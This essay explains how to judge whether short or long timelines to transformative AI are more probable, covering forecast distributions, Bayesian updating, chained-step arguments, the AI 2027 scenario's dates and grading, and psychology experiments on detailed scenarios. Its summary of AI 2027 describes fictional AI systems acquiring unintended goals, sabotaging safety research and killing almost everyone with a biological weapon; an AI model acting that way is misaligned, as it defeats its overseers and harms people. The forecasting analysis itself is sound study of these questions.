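# Judging whether short or long timelines to transformative AI are more probable

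## What it means to say that one timeline is more probable than another

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s. People with "short timelines" expect AI to change the world drastically within a few years, while people with "long timelines" expect the change to take decades, if it comes at all. Which view is right affects how soon governments should write rules and which research is worth starting. Well-informed people still give very different dates.

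Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks because the forecasts are about different milestones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" (quoted by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought). In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of their milestone by 2043 at 0.4%. Their milestone was AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at scale and for less than $25 an hour. They wrote that superhuman AI would not qualify if it remained expensive, so Amodei's forecast could be entirely right without refuting theirs.

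### The milestone, the distribution and the cut-off date

The most important milestone in this debate is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the world are of civilisational size, such as a doubling of the rate of technological progress. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. The AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It can do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human labour. Or it can itself be the technology that drives the transition, such as through surveillance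 or weapons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, would very likely count. So would a system that sped up science enormously but lacked many human abilities.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a named milestone arrives. The figures below are an invented example of one forecaster's view, at the end of 2026, of when AI will be able to do any job that people do at a computer.

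| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 26% | 26% |
| 2032–2036 | 18% | 44% |
| 2037–2041 | 12% | 56% |
| 2042–2046 | 9% | 65% |
| 2047–2051 | 7% | 72% |
| After 2051, or never | 28% | – |

The right-hand column is the cumulative probability. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%, which falls in 2039 if the years from 2037 to 2041 have equal shares. The mode is the most likely year. Suppose the forecaster splits the 26% for the first five years into 3%, 5%, 7%, 6% and 5%, and gives no later year more than 4%. Then the mode is 2029, ten years before the median, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 15%.

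Real timelines tend to have this lopsided shape because the date can't lie in the past but can lie very far in the future. Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is a forecaster known for early dates, and his distribution peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030.

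Short timelines are more probable than long ones if more than half of the probability lies before a stated cut-off date, which means that the median comes before the cut-off. The probability of "never" counts towards long timelines. In the table, 44% lies before the end of 2036 and 56% before the end of 2041, so the same forecaster favours long timelines at the earlier cut-off and short timelines at the later one. The question has no answer without a cut-off, and the customary cut-off has changed over time. Ord, following an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short" meant something like ten to twenty years. Many defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

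Changing the milestone can reverse the answer just as easily. The chance that the systems in the table arrive by the end of 2041 is 56%, but if they need five more years to transform the economy, the chance of a transformed economy by that date is 44%.

People also make a looser comparison between two windows of years. Ord mentions cautious commentators who think ten to twenty years is more likely than just a few. They may be right even if neither window has half the probability, and the longer window has an advantage simply because it contains more years. In the table, the ten years from 2032 to 2041 have a probability of 30% and the five years before them have 26%, although the average year is more likely in the earlier window (5.2% against 3%).

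### Possible, plausible, most likely, more likely than not

In the invented distribution, arrival by 2029 is possible, since nothing known rules it out. It is also plausible, meaning that its probability of 15% is too large to ignore. 2029 is the most likely single year, but arrival by then is still much less likely than not, and the forecaster would put the odds against it at nearly six to one.

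People don't always distinguish these in ordinary speech. Someone who says "It will most likely be 2029" may mean only that 2029 is the mode, with a probability of 7%, but a listener will usually hear a claim of more than 50%. Read strictly, Amodei's sentence about 2026 and 2027 is a claim about where the peak lies. A month later he wrote that such capabilities would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", which is a very strong cumulative claim. Only the later statement commits him to short timelines at a 2030 cut-off.

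A detailed story of early arrival can show that an early date is possible, and can help make it plausible if no step is absurd. To show that early arrival is more likely than late, its author would have to weigh it and every other story of early arrival against every story in which something takes longer. People seldom tell stories of delay, because they are dull to read. Ord notes that many media outlets reported *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with others, as a precise prediction when the writers had meant it as an illustration. Psychologists can test by experiment whether vivid detail itself inflates readers' probability estimates.

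### Probability and planning weight

An early date can also deserve weight in planning because the stakes are high, even if it is less likely than not. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 if AI arrives early. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, the expected saving is 5, five times the cost. The planner should prepare, even though there is a 90% chance that the preparation will prove to have been too early.

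Karnofsky reasoned this way in 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He said the 10% estimate was important to Open Philanthropy's plan to rank the risks of AI so highly. Open Philanthropy later repeated the figure as "≥10%" by 2036, and conceded that its view of AI's chances in the coming decades was very contentious. A funder can change its priorities because transformative AI might arrive by a certain date while still thinking, as a 10% estimate implies, that it probably won't.

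People can also have reason to give late dates more weight when planning. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have any effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a philosopher's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires only that short timelines be plausible. The philosopher argues that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, will come eventually, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty, on this view, leaves at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. Nor can anyone be confident that humanity would long survive it, and people might gradually lose control of their affairs even without a sudden jump in capabilities. The philosopher concludes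 that AI calls for urgent research and precaution, as any credible near-term risk of this kind does. Someone could accept all of these premises and still have a median estimate of 2090 for the arrival of superintelligence.

A commenter objected that 1% was too high, because any single decade in which superintelligence might arrive has a chance "way less than 1%" and only evidence could raise it. The commenter saw little such evidence, because current language models lack, among other things, the ability to notice which skills they are missing and learn them efficiently. The commenter added that even a 1% chance wouldn't support the conclusion, since AI risk already gets plenty of attention and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This last objection is to the planning weight, and its merit doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

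The objection to the probability depends on the starting point. If superintelligence is sure to come eventually and every decade is equally likely, a 1% chance per decade spreads the possible dates over a hundred decades. "Way less than 1%" therefore implies that the date could fall almost anywhere in several thousand years, or that superintelligence will probably never come, and the commenter argued for neither. The philosopher replied that decades shouldn't all get the same probability, and that one with startling progress, in which a fair number of experts think superintelligence may be close, should get more than the average. The commenter answered with the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea had good reason to be excited about Charles Babbage's design for a programmable machine, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. The philosopher could accept this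 example, because saying that something has more than a 1% chance is, as the philosopher insisted, very different from saying that it will happen. Lovelace could reasonably have thought her own decade more promising than most and still been 99% sure that progress would soon run into an obstacle.

Another participant in the thread started from a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Cutting that by a factor of five for the coming decade leaves 0.5%, which the participant still thought worth worrying about. The same person strongly agreed that there would probably be no AGI within ten years.

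### How far evidence moves the odds

The two sides of that exchange differed about a prior, the probability before looking at the details, and about how much the details should change it. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart. In its odds form it reads:

odds of short to long after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if timelines are short, divided by its probability if they are long. Suppose the prior is 30% for short timelines and 70% for long ones, and some evidence is twice as likely if timelines are short. The odds go from 30:70 to 60:70, and the probability of short timelines rises to 60/130, or about 46%. Even evidence this strong leaves long timelines more probable. With this prior, the ratio has to exceed 70/30, or about 2.3, for short timelines to become more probable.

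Much of the evidence people cite in this debate has a far smaller likelihood ratio. Suppose that a year of rapid progress on tests of AI ability has a probability of 0.9 if the milestone is near and 0.8 if it is far off, because progress can be rapid for years and then slow down well before the milestone. The ratio is 1.125, which raises the probability of a short timeline from 30% to 32.5%. The evidence feels persuasive because it fits the short hypothesis very well, but it fits the long one nearly as well. Eight such findings would raise the probability from 30% to above 50% if they were independent of one another under each hypothesis. But if scores on eight tests all rise because one new model is better, the eight results are closer to a single finding.

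"Long" also covers several different hypotheses: with a cut-off of 2036, it includes arrival in 2037, arrival in 2150 and no arrival ever. Rapid progress may be strong evidence against the last two while hardly helping to distinguish 2035 from 2040. Someone could therefore learn that transformative AI won't take a century and still have a median arrival date after 2036.

The same arithmetic applies to another complaint from the forum thread, that a 2% chance of AGI within a decade is unfalsifiable. A commenter wrote that if the decade passes without AGI, people who had said 2%, 20% or 60% could all still think they were right. They could, but the outcome would count more against the higher forecasts. A decade without AGI favours a forecaster who said 0.002% over one who said 2% by a factor of only 1.02, so the complaint holds there, but over one who said 60% by a factor of 2.5. It would therefore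 be weak evidence against a forecast that short timelines are merely plausible, and stronger evidence against a forecast that they are more probable than long ones.

### Whether either side bears a burden of proof

Many people feel that a claim as strange as transformative AI needs exceptionally good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky tried to turn this feeling into something one can calculate. He suggested that when a claim seems "too wild", there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, when a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of all the other startups. The listener has in effect chosen a prior, and the founder has to supply enough evidence to overcome it.

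The least favorable prior Karnofsky considered applies to his broader thesis that this may be the most important century in history, to which he gave a probability of 15–30%. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and most of them can't be the most important. He argued that there are far fewer serious candidates, since technological progress has compounded for only a small part of human history, and arrived at a prior of about 1 in 1,000 for a given century. He acknowledged that this is still roughly a hundredfold below his estimate. To get from that prior to 15–30%, the remaining evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430. To narrow the gap, he pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before, and that serious work on AI is less than a century old.

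Economic growth gives a different prior. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two hundred years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky replied that growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one projection of that pattern gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warned against relying on it. He also granted that the steady growth of the last two centuries made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. He found one period of clear over-optimism among experts about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, rather than the unbroken series of failed forecasts that people remember.

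His milestone was AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The essay therefore defends arrival within the century, and his estimates make long timelines much more probable than short ones if the cut-off is 2036. Readers who take it as a defence of short timelines in today's sense are using a different cut-off from the essay's.

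The size of the burden depends on the claim. One base-rate estimate that Karnofsky cites, which uses almost no information about AI itself, puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%. Raising that to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is why he could say that the burden was not enormous. Raising it to just over 50% requires a ratio of 11.5. Starting from the forum participant's 0.5%, a ratio of 2 is enough to reach the 1% that the *Basic Argument* requires, while showing that AGI is more likely than not requires a ratio of about 200.

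In that thread, one commenter held that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes them. Another doubted that this burden falls on people who merely call the chance non-negligible, given that serious scientists are pursuing AGI and making progress. Both have a point, but about different claims. Neither side of the short-or-long question should be exempt from the burden of proof. The two probabilities add up to one, so a person who gives short timelines 5% has given long timelines 95%, and should explain the prior behind that figure as much as anyone else. Karnofsky objected that most of the "too wild" arguments are too general, because they would lead people who really did live in the most important century to the wrong answer.

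### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Arguments for an early date often rely on a chain of events in which AI companies automate programming, then automate AI research, research speeds up, the new systems surpass human experts, and businesses and governments adopt them quickly. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A reader can therefore accept that each step is probable and still think the conclusion is more likely false than true. At 90% per step, the chance rises to 59%.

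Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the same arithmetic to argue against early arrival. The first five of their ten steps are algorithms for AGI (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than humans (40%), running costs under $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and a massive expansion of chip and power production (46%). These multiply to about 1.1%. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-prompted delay, war, pandemic and depression. The chance of avoiding all five is 38%, which brings the total to 0.4%. They acknowledge that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would have to average 93% for the total to exceed 50%.

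Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can give too low an estimate, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry, illustrates it with an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of at most 50%, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. The entry suggests that when people imagine the early stages have succeeded, they don't adjust nearly enough for what they would learn from that success. They also avoid giving very high probabilities and overlook ways around a stage.

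Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny this, saying that they conditioned each step on the earlier ones and that this gave quite different numbers for several steps. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic still found the case "unnecessarily conjunctive" because a large success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would make cheap hardware less necessary. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2. One of the two researchers replied that conditional probabilities deal with exactly this problem.

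They deal with it only if the steps are necessary, which depends on the milestone. For AI that does nearly all human work cheaply, robots and low running costs are part of the definition. Karnofsky's transformative AI could arrive through scientific research alone, so it might require neither. Removing those two steps and keeping the other estimates raises the probability from 0.4% to about 4%. That is still low, but the tenfold increase comes entirely from changing the milestone.

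A plain chain is the right model when there is only one way to reach an outcome. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends using one to estimate the chance that doctors will someday revive a frozen person, because he sees no significant alternative path. When there are several ways, the probability of one chain is only a lower bound on the total. Suppose that a second route to transformative AI, say through some method unlike today's language models, also has a 33% chance and is independent of the first. The chance that both fail is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Early arrival is then more likely than not, even though each route alone is more likely to fail than to succeed.

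The independence of the routes matters because rival routes to AI use the same chips and investors, and a war over Taiwan would stop them all at once. If the two chains share two of their five steps, the chance of at least one success falls from 55% to 49%, and long timelines are again more probable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes another source of error, which is that someone who lists many routes and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely. People usually say that the case "is disjunctive" without writing out the calculation, which leaves the listener to assume a high probability.

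## The AI 2027 scenario and what its authors believed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story of transformative AI arriving early. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, to produce it. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, who runs the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

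The story opens in mid-2025, and until the end of 2026 it mostly follows AI systems as they get better at programming. By early 2026, they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027, OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, has almost automated coding, and China steals the weights of its best model, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. AI systems then increasingly take over the research that produces their successors, so each generation speeds up the development of the next. They pass human level in mid-2027, and by early 2028 they are much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

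The systems acquire goals their makers never intended. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and an employee who quit leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

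Lifland explained the scenario's purpose in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. People worried about AI often talked about what could happen, but he thought nobody had played a plausible future through to the end. He expected a concrete story to let readers say which events they disagreed with, and to feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped it would "make our 3-5 year timeline feel plausible" or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. The story could do both even if its date was less likely than not to be right.

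### Detail against likelihood

The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Lifland described this as a trade-off, since a vague story is more likely to be true but gives readers less to argue with. The authors also tried to include some events that were individually unlikely. Lifland explained why using the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely option will leave that event out of a three-year story, even though it has a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in those three years. He thinks they probably included too few unlikely events.

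The authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would step in, but they filled in smaller details that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI acquires in the story, and added that any other specific guess would also have been unlikely.

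### The authors' own dates

The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when work on the scenario began in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. A third author put the scenario at around the 20th percentile of his own timeline, meaning he saw a 20% chance of arrival that early or earlier, and his median was in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is the same position counted from the slow end. He and the remaining team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

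When they published, none of the five authors thought the story's date was more likely than not. Alexander said they had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Lifland recalled that moving the story by even a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. The group's forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) put 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but their ranges extended to 2040 or past 2050.

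Lifland later collected both men's median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older forecasts are for similar milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
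| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Ord's essay for Forethought also gives an 80% interval for Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which peaks in 2028 and has a 27% chance of arrival by then. The interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, so at least 10% of the probability lay before the end of 2027. That leaves at most 17% for 2028, his most likely year, or odds of about five to one against it.

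Ord also split Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. It gave 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to later years. Kokotajlo therefore favoured long timelines by more than two to one if the cut-off is January 2029, but gave short ones 63% if it is January 2033. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and he thinks that is a better summary than "four years".

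### How newspapers read the dates

At the end of 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the mistakes by outlet. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode, or most likely date, with the date the new model gave when every parameter was set to its median, and the *Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.

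Comparing the mode of 2027 with the later median overstates the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year. His median moved from mid-2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in Lifland's record. Starting from the mode instead gives three and a half years. Four of the papers also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but the default display used Lifland's parameters, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

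The reporters had some excuse, because the scenario has a year in its title and its introduction calls it the authors' "best guess". The foreword described the story as one of many possible futures, and in the launch post, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain". But the authors concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. It took them until November 2025 to add a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been the mode and that their medians were later.

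### Grading the scenario against events

The authors included many predictions in the scenario that people could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario places thirteen months after publication would take twenty months. The authors later revised the figure to about 75%.

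Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) did their next full grading in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They thought the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They counted the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss, because in the story the Chinese government has by then merged the country's AI projects and made buying chips a high priority, and they saw no sign of either. Their largest error was on public salience (how prominent AI is in people's minds). They suspected that they had picked a poor survey question to measure it, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They also judged that real AI companies had weaker security than the fictional one.

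The results behind the 65% figure varied widely between measures. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that in the grading for 2025, uplift, the authors' term for how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in real work. Company revenue was closer to the prediction, at 80%, and one of the authors replied that it had since overtaken it. The AI Futures Project answered that its starting estimate of uplift had been too high, because the scenario came out before a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Uplift in late 2025 was about what they had thought it was at the start of the year.

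The grade also depends on who assigns it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's post from autumn 2025, put events only about one month behind the story after six months, or roughly 83% of the pace. The AI 2027 authors graded their own work and chose the measures, though a grade of 65% doesn't suggest they were generous to themselves.

In November 2026 the assessment changed sharply. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was substantially accelerating the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to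 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They put this five months ahead of the scenario. (The 1.7 refers to overall progress, which includes the effect of more computing power, so it isn't comparable with the story's 1.5 for software.)

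The authors changed their forecasts within days. One milestone they forecast is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Previously 2027 had been a most likely year, which is a weaker claim than saying the first milestone would probably arrive by then.

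Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger very seriously, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline.

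### What the record proves

When part of a scenario comes true, how strongly that supports the rest depends on how likely the same record would have been if AGI were decades away. Suppose that in April 2025 someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Arrival by then would require benchmark scores, data centres and revenue to grow fast, so if AGI was going to arrive in time, the chance of seeing 70–90% of the scenario's pace by August 2026 was high, say 80%. But they could also have grown fast for a year or two and then stalled in 2028, or kept growing without ever leading to AGI. If the chance of the same record without AGI by 2030 was 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the 20% rises to 33%. This person should then have taken short timelines more seriously but still thought long ones twice as likely.

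Kokotajlo has described the scenario as about two years of ordinary growth in AI abilities, followed by an intelligence explosion that is much harder to predict. A forecaster with a median of 2045 could have written nearly the same chapters on 2025 and 2026. The same is true of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander praised for describing the next four years so well. The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how AI companies and their products develop, but it doesn't test his predictions about what happens when AI takes over AI research.

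The two views differ most over that takeover, and METR's finding bears on it directly. Even people who expected short timelines hadn't foreseen so much acceleration so soon. The group's most aggressive model, run with Kokotajlo's parameters, had given it a probability of less than 4%, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result that surprised both sides can still be evidence for one of them. Suppose an acceleration this large had an 8% chance if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 1% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and the person at 33% should move to 80%.

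That calculation assumes METR's estimate is correct. If there was also a 3% chance in either case that METR would report such an acceleration by mistake, the chance of seeing the report was about 11% with early arrival and 4% without it. The ratio falls to 2.75, and the person moves to 58%. These inputs are invented, but they show why the redactions matter so much. A small chance of error that is the same under both hypotheses makes a very surprising result much weaker evidence.

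Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers contrary evidence from data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. Naam found that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messy. If he is right, rapidly rising benchmark scores are compatible with long timelines. METR's figure of 1.9 is itself based on benchmark scores. Both findings might be accurate, since METR studied Anthropic and Naam relied mainly on OpenAI's data. But if AI research is about to automate itself, faster progress on real tasks should soon appear at more than one company.

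The forecast for 2027 also distinguishes short timelines from long ones, and it can be tested soon. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed down, that will be strong evidence against the November forecasts but hardly any against a median forecast of 2045. China's failure to merge its AI projects is weak evidence for or against either forecast.

### Does so much detail make the date improbable?

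Readers often object that a story with so many details is almost certain to be false. They are right about the story as a whole. For example, five independent details with a 20% chance each would all come true only about once in 3,000 tries. The authors agree, and one of them wrote that the details of both endings were very likely wrong.

But the arrival date doesn't depend on most of the scenario's details. AI could still automate research in 2027 if China never stole the weights, if nobody leaked a memo, or if the AI acquired quite different goals. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios in which it does, and the published scenario contributes almost nothing to that sum. Any real future will also contain many events nobody would have bet on, whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2060.

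This reply removes one reason to think the date improbable, but it isn't evidence for the date. The date does depend on a few of the story's steps. One critic pointed to the step in which AI systems begin to reason through internal signals that they carry forward, instead of through written text. The critic thought this would need a breakthrough at least as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that nobody could say how long it would take. Others in the discussion thought existing methods might get around the problem. Anyone who accepts the critic's point has a reason to expect a later date.

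The forecast date also depends on there being no deliberate slowdown. Since August 2026 the authors have stated that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which some of their earlier forecasts left unclear. By November there was some reason to doubt that assumption. The Indian Express reports that Amodei had called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If a slowdown is likely, the real probability of early arrival is lower than the authors' figures.

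Kokotajlo's forecast, made in early 2026, implies about a 50% chance of AGI, as the authors define it, by the end of 2030 and roughly 80% by the end of 2040. The 80% figure is interpolated between 76% in January 2037 and 90% at some point after 2050. The November forecasts already put the probability before 2028 at 35–65% if nobody slows down, so the authors' probabilities for the end of 2030 must be higher under that condition.

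## What experiments show about the effect of scenarios on probability judgements

The date in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on most of the story's details, but the details may still affect how likely readers think the date is. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, in experiments about floods, illnesses, cars that won't start and the futures of countries. They found that a fuller description of the same outcome usually makes it seem more probable.

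### Details that make an outcome seem likelier

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people who read her description thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Almost everyone who read only that she was a 31-year-old woman got the order right.

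They also tested forecasts, asking 245 Canadian students in April 1982 about events in 1983, and in July asking 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and others the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
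|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| A complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in US oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

To be consistent, the students who gave 3.1% to a flood caused by an earthquake would have to give at least 3.1% to a flood from any cause, which is more than the other students gave. So mentioning a cause made the flood itself seem more likely, as well as the story about it. A story in which transformative AI arrives by a certain date could make that date seem more likely in the same way.

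The effect was smallest in the question about oil, and Tversky and Kahneman suspected this was because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices. In their questions about crimes, suggesting a motive made a crime seem more likely when the motive was reasonable, fairly probable in itself and not obvious. For many newspaper readers, AI that automates AI research probably meets all three conditions.

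Some psychologists object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, so people may be judging how coherent a story is. Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a version without the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours appeared in 20 rolls. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter one must appear whenever the longer one does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

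People might also have read the statement about a break in relations as meaning a break without an invasion. The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one of the two statements and had no other statement to contrast it with.

Neither reply shows how much *AI 2027* changes its readers' probability estimates. The events in the table were all rare, and the psychologists acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors. A threefold increase on 0.14% doesn't mean that a reader who already gives a date a 30% chance would also triple that estimate.

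### Possibilities that nobody lists

People also underestimate the probability of whatever a description leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for specific causes, such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with three major branches missing from the diagram. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have grown by the number of cars the first group had assigned to the missing branches, but it grew by only about half that.

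College students made the same mistake. Splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, while adding detail throughout the diagram had only small effects. This suggests that the number of separate possibilities listed may matter more than how fully each one is described.

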